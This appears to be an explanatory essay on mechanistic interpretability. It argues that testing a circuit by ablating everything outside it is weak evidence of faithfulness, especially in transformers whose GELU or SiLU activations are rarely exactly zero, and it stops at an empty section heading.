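# Why pruning pathways is a weak test of faithfulness in transformers with dense activations

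## What does it mean to test an explanation by removing parts of a network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which parts of a trained neural network produce a behaviour, and by what steps. An explanation usually consists of a small set of parts and the role of each. To check it, researchers keep those parts, disable the rest and run the network again. If the answers stay the same, they take that as support for the explanation. How strong that support is depends on how the network computes.

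### Neurons and transformers

A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each number it receives by a learned weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get a number z, the pre-activation. A fixed function φ, the nonlinearity, turns z into the activation φ(z), which is the neuron's output. ReLU, a well-known nonlinearity, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into exactly zero. Without a nonlinearity between them, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear map.

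Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, arrange their neurons around a running total. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, which has one vector per token position and to which every layer adds. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, lightly adapted, layer i does this:

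rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + attnᵢ + mlpᵢ

Here attnᵢ is the summed output of the layer's attention heads and mlpᵢ the output of its MLP layer.

An attention head moves information between positions. At each token, it computes a query vector and compares it with key vectors from that position and all earlier ones. It turns these comparisons into positive weights that sum to one, then uses them to average the value vectors from the same positions. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately. It maps the residual stream to a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinearity, and maps the activations back to the width of the stream.

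A normalisation step rescales the stream before the heads or neurons receive it. This step was traditionally LayerNorm and is now usually RMSNorm, according to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025). RMSNorm divides every entry of the vector by the root mean square of all the entries, so the input to each component depends on the size of everything earlier components have added. After the last layer, the model normalises once more and multiplies by an unembedding matrix to produce one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

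The residual stream is the only channel between components in different layers or at different positions, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. Because the stream is a sum, a head in layer 2 can affect a head in layer 9 without relying on the layers between them.

### Pathways and ablation

This makes it natural to draw the model as a graph. A component is any part we can remove or replace: a neuron, a head, a whole layer, or a single connection between two of these. A pathway is a set of retained components that connects input to output. Transformer researchers usually call it a circuit.

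In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) described how researchers typically find a circuit. They pick a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it and a measure of success, and decide how finely to divide the model. Then they remove as many components and connections as they can without losing the behaviour. Conmy and colleagues automated the removal step. One of their tests used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a year after 1517. Their algorithm kept 68 of the about 32,000 connections in the language model GPT-2 small.

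"Cutting" is a figure of speech, though. Later layers still expect an input of the usual shape, so nothing actually leaves the network. What researchers do is overwrite a component's activation with another value, and this is what ablation means. The substitute value is the baseline, which may be zero, an average or the component's activation on some other input, and the choice can change the result a great deal. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write the pruned model as

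C(x) = M(x | do(a = ã)) for every activation a outside the circuit C

where M is the full model, x the input and ã the baseline. The "do", borrowed from causal inference, marks a value that the experimenter sets by hand. Everything inside the circuit still computes as usual, but on inputs that now contain the substituted values. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies that rely on this procedure and found that no two of them carried it out in the same way.

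### The IOI circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied language-model circuit. In its task, indirect object identification (IOI), a model must finish a sentence with the right one of two names. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer, gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, averaged 3.56 and is the usual measure of performance on the task.

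Wang and colleagues propose that the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one left over. Their circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and detect the repetition. Induction Heads, which depend on Previous Token Heads, produce a similar signal by another route. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the Name Mover Heads' attention to "John". The Name Movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy that name to the output. Heads are labelled by layer and number, counting from zero, and the three Name Movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0.

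The remaining two classes fit the explanation less well. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the name they attend to, which reduces the model's confidence in the right answer. Backup Name Mover Heads copy the name only when experimenters remove the ordinary Name Mover Heads.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it, replacing the head's activation with its average over sentences of the same form that used three unrelated names, so that no name recurred. They did this separately at each token position, so a head that belongs to the circuit only at the last token was ablated everywhere else. This left 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position intact. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, or 87% of the full model's performance.

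The 87% figure reflects not only the 26 heads but also the MLP layers, normalisation and embeddings, which the ablation left intact. GPT-2 small could not do the task when every MLP layer after the first was knocked out.

### Keeping only the pathway, or removing only the pathway

Wang and colleagues' 87% comes from a keep-only test, which ablates everything outside the pathway. If the behaviour survives, the pathway is sufficient for it. A remove-only test ablates the pathway and leaves the rest of the model alone. If the behaviour collapses, the pathway is necessary for it. Many papers call the keep-only result "faithfulness" and the remove-only result "completeness", as *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) does. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports both for a circuit of just 11 neurons, which scored 0.95 on the keep-only test, where 1 is perfect, and 0.2 on the remove-only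 test, where 0 is perfect.

A pathway can pass either test and fail the other. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical parallel routes, either of which can produce the answer. The model still produces the answer if only one route is kept, so that route is sufficient. It also produces the answer if that route is deleted, because the other remains, so the route is not necessary. An explanation that named only this route would get a perfect keep-only score while leaving out half of what the model does.

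The opposite case arises when the answer needs two things together. Removing either one breaks the behaviour, but neither can produce it alone. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) describes this as a circuit that performs one sub-step of the task and is necessary but not sufficient. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the four language models it studied. Ablating the 20 top-ranked connections pushed the score below 0.1, although the circuits that could sustain the behaviour by themselves were often large.

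Wang and colleagues also devised a stricter check that combines the two tests. It ablates the same group of heads K, chosen from the circuit, in both the circuit and the full model, and compares the results. If the circuit then fails at the task but the full model still performs it, the full model contains something that the circuit lacks. There are too many possible groups to test them all. Random groups and whole classes of heads produced only small gaps between the circuit and the full model, but a greedy search for the worst group found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the IOI circuit is incomplete by this criterion, the hardest they set.

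"Sufficient" also has a weaker sense that is easy to confuse with the keep-only one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the next position, and a neuron in the following layer combines it with "Peace". If we run this model on random words but paste in the neuron's activation from the original phrase, the model outputs "Prize" again, so the neuron counts as sufficient to restore the behaviour. But the pasted activation already includes the effect of the head's copying. This kind of experiment finds a cross-section of the pathway, whereas a keep-only test requires a pathway that works all the way from the input.

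### Faithfulness and its score

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the computation the model actually carries out. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for treating it as a matter of degree, since no explanation may be able to meet a yes-or-no standard. Nobody can observe the match directly in a large trained model, so researchers measure the pruned model's output instead. They often call this measurement "faithfulness" too, but "faithfulness score" is a safer name.

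A common version appears in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), and Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, adopted it for a benchmark that compares methods of finding circuits:

F = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

The task measure m is typically a logit difference. The term m(model) is its value in the intact model, m(circuit) its value with everything outside the circuit ablated, and m(empty) its value with every component ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than a fully ablated model, and a score of 1 that it reaches the same m as the full model. (The 87% for the IOI circuit is a simpler ratio, with no term for the empty circuit.)

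A hypothetical model has a logit difference of 4 when intact and 1 when everything is ablated. Three components account for the gap of 3, with P adding 3, Q adding 1.2 and N subtracting 1.2.

| Components kept | m(circuit) | F |
|---|---|---|
| P and N | 2.8 | 1.8 / 3 = 0.6 |
| P | 4.0 | 3.0 / 3 = 1.0 |
| P and Q | 5.2 | 4.2 / 3 = 1.4 |
| P, Q and N | 4.0 | 3.0 / 3 = 1.0 |

F rises above 1 when the pruned components, taken together, work against the right answer. The second row is more worrying, because P alone gets a perfect score even though the circuit omits the other two components, whose effects cancel. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this and call it an unsolved problem, because real models contain heads that work against the right answer, such as the Negative Name Movers. Scores above 1 are not rare either. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer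 Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.486 for IOI circuits found by an automated method.

Whether a faithfulness score of 1.4 is better or worse than 1 depends on the aim. Mueller and colleagues point out that the literature has used "faithfulness" for two aims: finding the components that help with a task, and finding every component that affects it, whether it helps or hurts. They replaced the single score with two, both computed over circuits of many sizes. The first is the area under the curve of F against circuit size, which rewards anything that raises performance. The second is the area between that curve and the line F = 1, which penalises departures in either direction. The second is clearly better for judging an account of what the model does, and by that standard 1.4 is as bad as 0.6.

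Conmy and colleagues use KL divergence instead of choosing a task measure. KL divergence compares the pruned model's probabilities for all possible next tokens with the full model's, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Whichever measure one picks, the experiment shows only that overwriting most of a network's activations produces an altered network whose outputs resemble the original's on a chosen set of prompts. A claim about the original network also requires that the retained components do the same work in both networks and that the overwritten components contributed nothing that mattered to the original's outputs. Keep-only tests take both for granted when they are used as evidence of faithfulness, since they assume that if pruning preserves the output, the remaining pathway is the one the model used.

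## Why did pruning pathways seem to work in ReLU networks?

That assumption is easiest to defend in ReLU networks, because a large share of the neurons output zero on any given input. The evidence comes mostly from image classifiers.

### Exact zeros

A ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero whenever its total weighted input, including its bias, is negative. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, considered this an advantage because earlier methods for making activations sparse had left many of them small but non-zero. With randomly initialised weights, about half the hidden neurons in a ReLU network output zero. Glorot and colleagues also trained 200 networks to recognise handwritten digits, penalising large activations to different degrees. Accuracy did not suffer until around 85% of the activations were zero.

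Most of the experiments below use VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Each convolutional layer consists of channels, and each channel is a grid of neurons that apply the same small learned filter at different positions in the image. In *Network Trimming*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016) ran VGG-16 on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and counted how many neuron outputs were zero. The average share of zeros ranged from 31% in the second convolutional layer to 93% in the last.

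Here, a neuron is dead if its activation is zero on the input in question. Whitaker and Whitley (2023), in *Synaptic Stripping*, use the word more narrowly, for a neuron that outputs zero on every input and so can no longer learn. *AP* (2022) calls a neuron "dynamically dead" if it is zero on one input but may be active on another, and most of the dead neurons in this section are of that kind.

Suppose an experimenter sets a dead neuron to zero. The next layer's pre-activations are weighted sums, and the dead neuron already contributed w × 0 = 0 to each of them, so these sums and everything downstream stay the same. This is also true when all the dead neurons are set to zero at once, so the active neurons alone reproduce the network's output exactly on this input.

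This clean split between active and inactive parts holds for one input at a time. Hu and colleagues wanted a smaller network for all inputs, so they permanently deleted neurons that were zero on most images. After a first round of deletions in two layers, the share of images for which the right class was among the network's top five guesses fell from 88.4% to 85.9%, but retraining raised it above its original level.

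An exact zero can also be interpreted as the absence of whatever feature the neuron detects, such as a curve or a bird's eye, and a positive activation as its presence. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) adopt this interpretation in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* and argue that zero is a better baseline for neurons than for pixels. A pixel value of zero is black, and black may be part of the object. The interpretation depends on an assumption about what neurons represent, but deleting a neuron whose activation is already zero leaves the network's output unchanged whether or not that assumption is true.

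### Looking for the smallest pathway

If the active neurons suffice, perhaps a fraction of them would too. Khakzar and colleagues write this search, which they call the pruning objective, as

minimise over m: L(Φ(x), Φ(x; m ⊙ a)), subject to ‖m‖₀ ≤ κ

Φ(x) is the network's response to input x, and a is the vector of all its activations. The mask m is 1 for each neuron we keep and 0 for each neuron we remove, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. L measures how far the pruned response is from the original, ‖m‖₀ counts the neurons kept, and κ is the maximum number we allow. We find the smallest mask that preserves the response by lowering κ until the response starts to change.

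Nobody can try every mask in a large network, so researchers use approximations. The best known of these for single images is distillation guided routing, which Wang, Su and colleagues introduced in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (2018). (They are not the group that described the IOI circuit.) The method multiplies each channel's output by an adjustable number λ, called a gate. All gates start at 1, so that the gated network is at first identical to the original. Then, for one image, the method adjusts the gates to minimise

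L(f(x), f(x; Λ)) + γ Σ|λ|, with every λ ≥ 0

Here f(x) is the original network's set of class probabilities, f(x; Λ) is the gated network's, and L is the cross-entropy between them. The second term penalizes nonzero gates with weight γ = 0.05, which pushes gates towards zero. After 30 steps of gradient descent, the method selects the step with the lowest total loss among those that left the top prediction unchanged. The channels whose gates remain above zero form the pathway.

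On VGG-16, the pathways contained 13.5% of the channels on average, hence the often-quoted figure of about 87% sparsity. Wang, Su and colleagues also reported 12.0% for ResNet-50 and 22.4% for AlexNet, two other image classifiers. Simpler methods, which removed channels in order of weight size or activation size, changed the top prediction after removing only about 11% of them.

Dead channels alone cannot explain the 87%. By Hu and colleagues' averages, at most about 71% of VGG-16's convolutional channels can be entirely zero on a typical image, so guided routing must have removed active channels too.

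The pathways also did well on a remove-only test. Wang, Su and colleagues switched off the 1% of pathway channels with the largest gates, or 0.13% of all channels, and left the rest of the network intact. Accuracy fell by almost 34 percentage points, and it fell to nearly zero when they switched off the whole pathway. The gates also carried information about the image. Using only the gates, a simple classifier could tell ordinary photographs from adversarial ones, which have changes too small for people to notice that make a network misclassify them. The classifier scored about 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

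Other searches for small pathways were also encouraging. Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, built a separate pruned network for each class, with 90% fewer neurons in the higher layers. These networks recognised 98.6% of the images in their own class, though they also accepted 11% of the images from other classes. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, applied the objective to single channels inside a network instead of its final answer. One AlexNet channel depends on 12,864 earlier filter connections, but a pathway of just 13 produced activations closely correlated with the original channel's across 2,000 images. Other channels degraded quickly when pruned the same way.

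Two details of guided routing should make us cautious, however. First, the method rejects any set of gates that changes the network's top prediction, so the pruned network's top prediction always matches the original's. Second, Wang, Su and colleagues let gates rise above 1, up to a limit of 10, to compensate for the changes that gating causes. A retained channel can therefore pass on a much larger activation than it did in the original network, and the output is preserved partly because the method can rescale the channels it keeps.

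### How a dead neuron can end up in the pathway

Khakzar and colleagues asked whether pathways that satisfy the pruning objective are the ones the network used. They begin with the lemma that a dead neuron has a Shapley value of zero. A neuron's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it to every possible group of the other neurons in its layer. The proof repeats the arithmetic above for each group. The dead neuron adds 0 to the next layer's sums no matter which other neurons are switched off.

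The lemma takes one layer's activations as given, but pruning an earlier layer can change them, so a dead neuron may not stay dead. Many neurons are dead only because an active neuron inhibits them through a negative weight, and they can become active if we remove that neuron. Whitaker and Whitley deliberately do something similar to revive neurons that would otherwise stay dead. After each round of training, they delete the most negative tenth of the weights feeding each dead neuron. A network with two layers of 1,024 neurons finished training with 3 dead neurons with this method and 1,010 without it.

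A network with four neurons is enough to show what this does to a pruning test. Suppose that the first-layer activations on some input are a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 2, and that the rest of the network computes

b₁ = ReLU(a₁ − a₂)
b₂ = ReLU(a₂ − a₁)
y = b₁ + b₂/2

In the full network, b₁ = ReLU(1) = 1 and b₂ = ReLU(−1) = 0, so b₂ is inactive and y = 1. Pruning a₁ and b₁ sets both to zero, which removes the negative term from b₂'s input. Then b₂ = ReLU(2 − 0) = 2, and y is still 0 + 2/2 = 1.

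| | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a₁ and b₁ pruned | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

This result is perfect by the pruning objective, since half the neurons are gone and the response hasn't changed. But it is wrong as an explanation, because it attributes the answer to a₂ and b₂ even though b₂ contributed nothing to the original answer and a₂ lowered it. If a small change in the input raises a₂ from 2 to 2.4, y falls to 0.6 in the full network but rises to 1.2 in the pruned one.

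### How often it happens

To show that this can happen in a real network, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a deliberately bad pruning algorithm. It gives each neuron the score

s = |a × ∂Φ/∂a|

Each neuron's score is its activation times the slope of the response with respect to that activation, which estimates how much the response would change if the activation were set to zero. The algorithm removes the lowest-scoring neurons, recomputes all the scores on the pruned network, and repeats until it reaches the target size.

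This algorithm never removes a neuron whose current score is zero, whereas an ordinary greedy algorithm of this type would remove the dead neurons first, because they score zero. It can remove only active neurons, and each removal may activate some dead ones. It still pursues the pruning objective, because at each step it removes the active neurons that seem to matter least to the response.

Khakzar and colleagues ran several methods on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images, keeping 10% of the neurons. About 69% of the neurons that the bad algorithm kept had been dead in the original network. For guided routing, the figure was about 8% when the gates started at 1, and higher when they started at random values between 0 and 1. Every pruning method they tried kept some originally dead neurons, whether it kept 1%, 10% or 20% of the network.

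The 69% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the algorithm was built to produce it. It proves that such pathways exist in a real classifier, but it is little guide to how often a search for the right pathway would select one. The 8% figure is more informative, because guided routing was a serious attempt to find the right pathway. If every position in every channel counts as a neuron, Hu and colleagues' averages, weighted by layer size, imply that a little under half of VGG-16's neurons are at zero on a typical image. Nearly half the neurons in a random tenth of the network would therefore be inactive. Guided routing did much better than that, although 8% of the neurons it identified as critical had been inactive in the original network.

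The better and worse versions of guided routing have the same objective but differ in the starting value of the gates. Gates of 1 start the search at the original network, and 30 small steps do not take it very far away. Khakzar and colleagues think this is why Wang, Su and colleagues found meaningful pathways. If so, the pathways were meaningful because of the starting point, not the objective. The pathways from different pruning methods also had little in common, so Khakzar and colleagues conclude that many pathways satisfy the objective. In that case, satisfying the objective is not enough to identify the pathway the network used.

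Khakzar and colleagues also examined what the pathways respond to by restricting the network to a pathway and generating an image to maximize its response. For a photograph of figs, most of the pruning-based pathways produced images close to noise. Guided routing from gates of 1 was again the exception. Such images are suggestive at best, but they agree with the counts.

### Choosing neurons by contribution

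The remedy changes both how neurons are chosen and how the rest are treated. It scores every neuron once, on the intact network, and keeps the highest scorers. One version uses the same score s as the bad algorithm. The other uses integrated gradients, which averages the slope as the activations grow from zero to their actual values. Both scores multiply by the activation, so a dead neuron scores zero and is excluded from the pathway whenever the cut-off is above zero.

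In the four-neuron example, a₁ scores 3, a₂ scores 2, b₁ scores 1 and b₂ scores 0. The score is meant as a quick estimate of the effect of removing a neuron, but here it is a better measure of importance than removal itself. If we remove a₁ alone, b₂ becomes active and y stays at 1, so ablation would rate a₁ as irrelevant. The score avoids this error because it uses the slope, which describes only changes too small to activate b₂.

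Khakzar and colleagues then freeze the neurons outside the pathway at their original activations instead of setting them to zero. If we keep a₁ and b₁, a₂ stays at 2 and b₂ at 0. The network becomes y = ReLU(a₁ − 2), which gives 1 at a₁ = 3 and responds to small changes in a₁ exactly as the full network does. No dead neuron can become active, because every neuron still receives the same inputs as before.

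When everything outside the pathway is frozen at its original value, the output on the original input is correct for any choice of pathway, including a useless one, so preserving the output no longer counts as evidence. Khakzar and colleagues instead tested which pixels the pathways pointed to. They traced each pathway's gradient back to the image to get a map of the important pixels, deleted those pixels from the images, retrained a network on what was left and measured its accuracy. If the map is good, the retrained network should have little to learn from and its accuracy should be low. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) was 0.574 for the pathway maps, 0.584 for GradCAM, an established method of highlighting image regions, and 0.741 for integrated gradients applied directly to pixels.

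These results are good evidence that the selected neurons respond to parts of the image that matter, but weaker evidence that the pathway describes the network's computation, because the retraining test never runs the pathway itself.

### Why the pathway is locally linear

The pixel maps also rely on the frozen network being linear (strictly, linear plus a constant). It is linear as long as no ReLU neuron switches on or off, because the whole network is then a chain of weighted sums. The activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on and off.

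How far can the input move before the pattern changes? Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, derived the answer:

ε = min over all neurons of |z| / ‖∇z‖

A neuron switches when its pre-activation z crosses zero. Within the current activation pattern, z is linear in the input, and ‖∇z‖ is its steepest rate of change. The shortest distance to the switching point is therefore |z|/‖∇z‖, and the smallest such distance in the network sets the radius ε. In the example, with a₁ and a₂ as the inputs, z for b₁ is 1 and its gradient is (1, −1), which has length √2. The full network is linear within 1/√2, or about 0.71, of the point (3, 2).

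A single neuron whose pre-activation z is exactly zero would make the radius zero. Freezing removes this risk because a frozen neuron is constant and cannot switch. The neurons in the pathway all have positive contributions, so their pre-activations are all above zero. The radius is the smallest of finitely many positive ratios, so it is positive, and the pathway is linear with a constant gradient in some region around the input. A pathway from the pruning objective has no such guarantee, since it may include neurons that were dead.

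The proof does not establish how large the region is. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) found the linear regions of normally trained networks too small for useful robustness guarantees. Freezing most of the neurons removes many of the boundaries, but the nearest remaining boundary may still be very close to the image. The gradient accurately describes how the pathway responds to tiny changes in the image, but it may not describe the response to changes large enough to notice.

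### A check that needs exact zeros

This failure is easy to detect in ReLU networks. We run the intact network once, record which neurons are at zero, and check whether any of them appear in the pathway. In the four-neuron example, this check flags b₂ even though y is exactly right. However, it does not flag a channel that was already active in the intact network, even if the channel's gate has multiplied its output by ten.

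The check also works only if inactive neurons output exactly zero. Whitaker and Whitley note that transformers generally use GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU that lets some of a negative pre-activation through. A GELU neuron therefore almost always counts as active before pruning.

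## What changes when no activation is exactly zero?

GELU and its close relative SiLU have largely replaced ReLU in language models, mainly because networks train better with them. Both multiply the pre-activation z by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with z:

GELU(z) = z × Φ(z)
SiLU(z) = z × σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z. Some papers call SiLU "Swish". ReLU also multiplies z by a factor, but that factor jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, whereas the factors in GELU and SiLU never reach 0.

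| z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.154 | −0.189 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

*Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) proves that GELU is negative for every negative z and approaches zero without reaching it as z goes to −∞, and the same is true of SiLU. Rounding aside, the activation is therefore zero only when the pre-activation is exactly zero, which almost never happens. As z decreases from zero, both functions fall to a minimum and then rise back toward zero. The minimum is about −0.17 near z = −0.75 for GELU and about −0.28 near z = −1.28 for SiLU. A mildly negative pre-activation can thus produce an activation of larger magnitude than a strongly negative one. SiLU also approaches zero much more slowly than GELU, and at z = −3 its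 activation is about 35 times as large.

### Gated MLPs

Most current language models go a step further and give each MLP neuron two sets of input weights. If x is the normalised residual stream, the neuron's activation is

a = SiLU(g) × u, where g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x

The number g, called the gate, is the pre-activation, since it is what enters the nonlinearity. The other number, u, doesn't pass through any nonlinearity. For a whole layer the formula is

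MLP(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x))

where W_down maps the activations back to the residual stream. This design is known as SwiGLU, or GeGLU if GELU takes the place of SiLU. Llama and OLMo use SwiGLU and Gemma uses GeGLU, according to *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025). The dense Qwen3 models use SwiGLU too, as *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) notes.

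In a gated neuron, a negative pre-activation doesn't always mean a small activation. If g = −3 and u = 5, the activation is −0.142 × 5 = −0.71. This is about as large in magnitude as the activation of a neuron with g = 1 and u = 1, which is 0.73 and which most people would call active. A negative gate doesn't fix the sign either. If u is −5 instead, the first neuron's activation is +0.71. With ReLU, the activation at g = −3 would be zero for any value of u.

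### No removal is free

In a ReLU network, setting a dead neuron to zero costs nothing, and a single run of the intact network shows which neurons are dead. To see how much of this survives, we can take the four-neuron network from the previous section and replace ReLU with GELU in its second layer only. The first-layer activations stay at a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 2, and the output is still y = b₁ + b₂/2. Now

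b₁ = GELU(3 − 2) = 0.841
b₂ = GELU(2 − 3) = −0.159
y = 0.841 − 0.079 = 0.762

Setting b₂ to zero raises y to 0.841, a change of about 10%, where the ReLU version did not change at all.

Pruning a₁ and b₁, which in the ReLU version gave a perfect score for the wrong reason, now gives b₂ = GELU(2) = 1.954 and y = 0.977. Pruning no longer preserves the output exactly, but in a large network, a search that tolerates small errors could easily accept a pathway like this one. The earlier check no longer catches the mistake, because b₂ is now −0.159 in the intact network instead of zero. We can still see that b₂ changed a great deal, but a large ablation changes many neurons, including ones that belong in the pathway, and there is no longer a natural threshold between neurons that were in use and neurons that were not.

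Scoring neurons by activation times slope fixed the problem for ReLU, but with GELU it no longer automatically excludes inactive neurons. In the GELU network, b₁ scores 0.841 and b₂ scores 0.079, so whether b₂ is included in the pathway depends on the experimenter's cut-off. The proof that the frozen pathway is linear near the input also fails, because GELU is curved and the network is not exactly linear in any region, however small.

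### Small contributions can add up

The obvious alternative to requiring exact zero is to count a neuron as inactive if its activation, or its effect on the output, is below some threshold. Whether these neurons can safely be ignored depends on how their small effects combine.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons each, or about 459,000 neurons at every token position. Suppose that 10,000 of them, roughly 2%, each move the logit of the right answer by 0.001. If they all push in the same direction, together they move it by 10, nearly three times GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the IOI task. If each neuron's direction is random, most of the effects cancel and the total is typically about √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1, which hardly matters. But a slight imbalance, with 5,500 neurons pushing up and 4,500 pushing down, is enough to bring the total to 1.

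A magnitude threshold cannot distinguish these cases, because every neuron's effect has the same size in all of them. Ablating neurons one at a time cannot distinguish them either if we record only the size of each change. We have to remove the whole group at once and measure the effect, but that is the kind of test whose reliability is in question.

A small activation can also matter because of how it varies. Suppose a GELU neuron has a pre-activation of −0.5 after one word and −3 after another. Its activations are −0.154 and −0.004, and a later layer with a large enough weight on this neuron can respond differently to the two words. In a ReLU network, both activations would be zero and the difference would be lost.

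### Negative pre-activations and grammar

Language models use such differences, as Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) found in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*. They ranked neurons by how far the distribution of each neuron's pre-activations is from a bell curve, and called the top-ranked ones Wasserstein neurons, after the distance measure they used. These neurons tend to give very different pre-activations to inputs that are nearly alike. One of them, in the small language model Pythia 1.4B, separates "for" from "the". In eight of the ten pairs of tokens that this neuron pushed furthest apart, both pre-activations were negative.

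For a chosen set of neurons in every layer, the main experiment clamped negative pre-activations to zero before the nonlinearity and changed nothing else. This gave those neurons a hard cut-off like ReLU's. Clamping the top 2% of Wasserstein neurons doubled perplexity on Wikipedia text in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, while doubling it in Qwen3 8B took 5%. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when predicting text, so a perplexity of 6.5 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 6.5 equally likely tokens. Clamping the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect.

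A rise in perplexity could just mean that the model is damaged in general, so Kong and colleagues added a second control. They clamped enough of the lowest-ranked neurons to match the perplexity caused by clamping the top 1%. This took about 20% of the neurons in Qwen, 35 to 40% in Llama and 50% in Mistral. They then tested grammar with TSE, a set of about 350,000 sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. The model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

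| Accuracy on TSE (%) | Intact | Top 1% clamped | Matched control | Random 1% clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |

Llama and Mistral fell almost to chance accuracy. On BLiMP, a broader grammar test, the losses were in the same direction but much smaller, from 81.2% to 77.5% in Llama. Llama showed the opposite pattern on eight tests of reasoning and knowledge, where clamping the Wasserstein neurons lowered its average score by about 4 points and the matched control lowered it by about 11. The contrast is weaker in Qwen, where the two interventions did about equal damage on those tests.

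In the matched control, clamping a random 1% of neurons in Llama made almost no difference on any test, but clamping 40% of the least unusual neurons lowered reasoning and knowledge scores by 11 points. Someone who tested those neurons only in small batches might have concluded that their negative activations did nothing.

The damage seems to depend on what the activations encode, not just on their size. Kong and colleagues reversed the sign of the negative activations of the top 2% instead of setting them to zero. This keeps their size, and so largely preserves what the normalisation steps receive, yet Llama's perplexity rose from 6.50 to 2,277. Reversing a number moves it twice as far as zeroing it, so the comparison is not quite even, but doubling the shift hardly seems enough to account for a perplexity in the thousands.

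The experiment shows that a neuron can't be counted as inactive just because its pre-activation is negative, as it could be with ReLU. It does not show that every small activation matters. Zeroing the positive side of the Wasserstein neurons did more harm than zeroing the negative side, as one would expect. And in a gated model, clamping g at zero sets the whole activation to zero whatever u is, so some of the activations that the clamp removed may have been large.

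### Three meanings of "dense"

Even if almost every neuron is active, many may not be needed. The word "dense" makes it easy to miss why, because it has at least three meanings in this literature.

A model has dense activations if almost none of its activations are exactly zero, and dense weights if almost none of its learned weights are. Its computation is dense if it needs a large share of its components to produce a given output. A model can have one of these properties without the others. VGG-16 has dense weights, but a large share of its activations are zero. A GELU network has dense activations, but for a given output most of them might cancel out or point in directions that don't affect it. Researchers have also trained a few language models in which nearly all the weights are zero.

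With dense activations, there are no zero units that we can remove without changing the output, and no zeros to show which units an input left unused. Dense weights leave far more connections to choose among. Dense computation is the most serious of the three, because a small faithful pathway may not exist at all. It is also the only one we cannot measure by counting zeros.

### How many activations can go?

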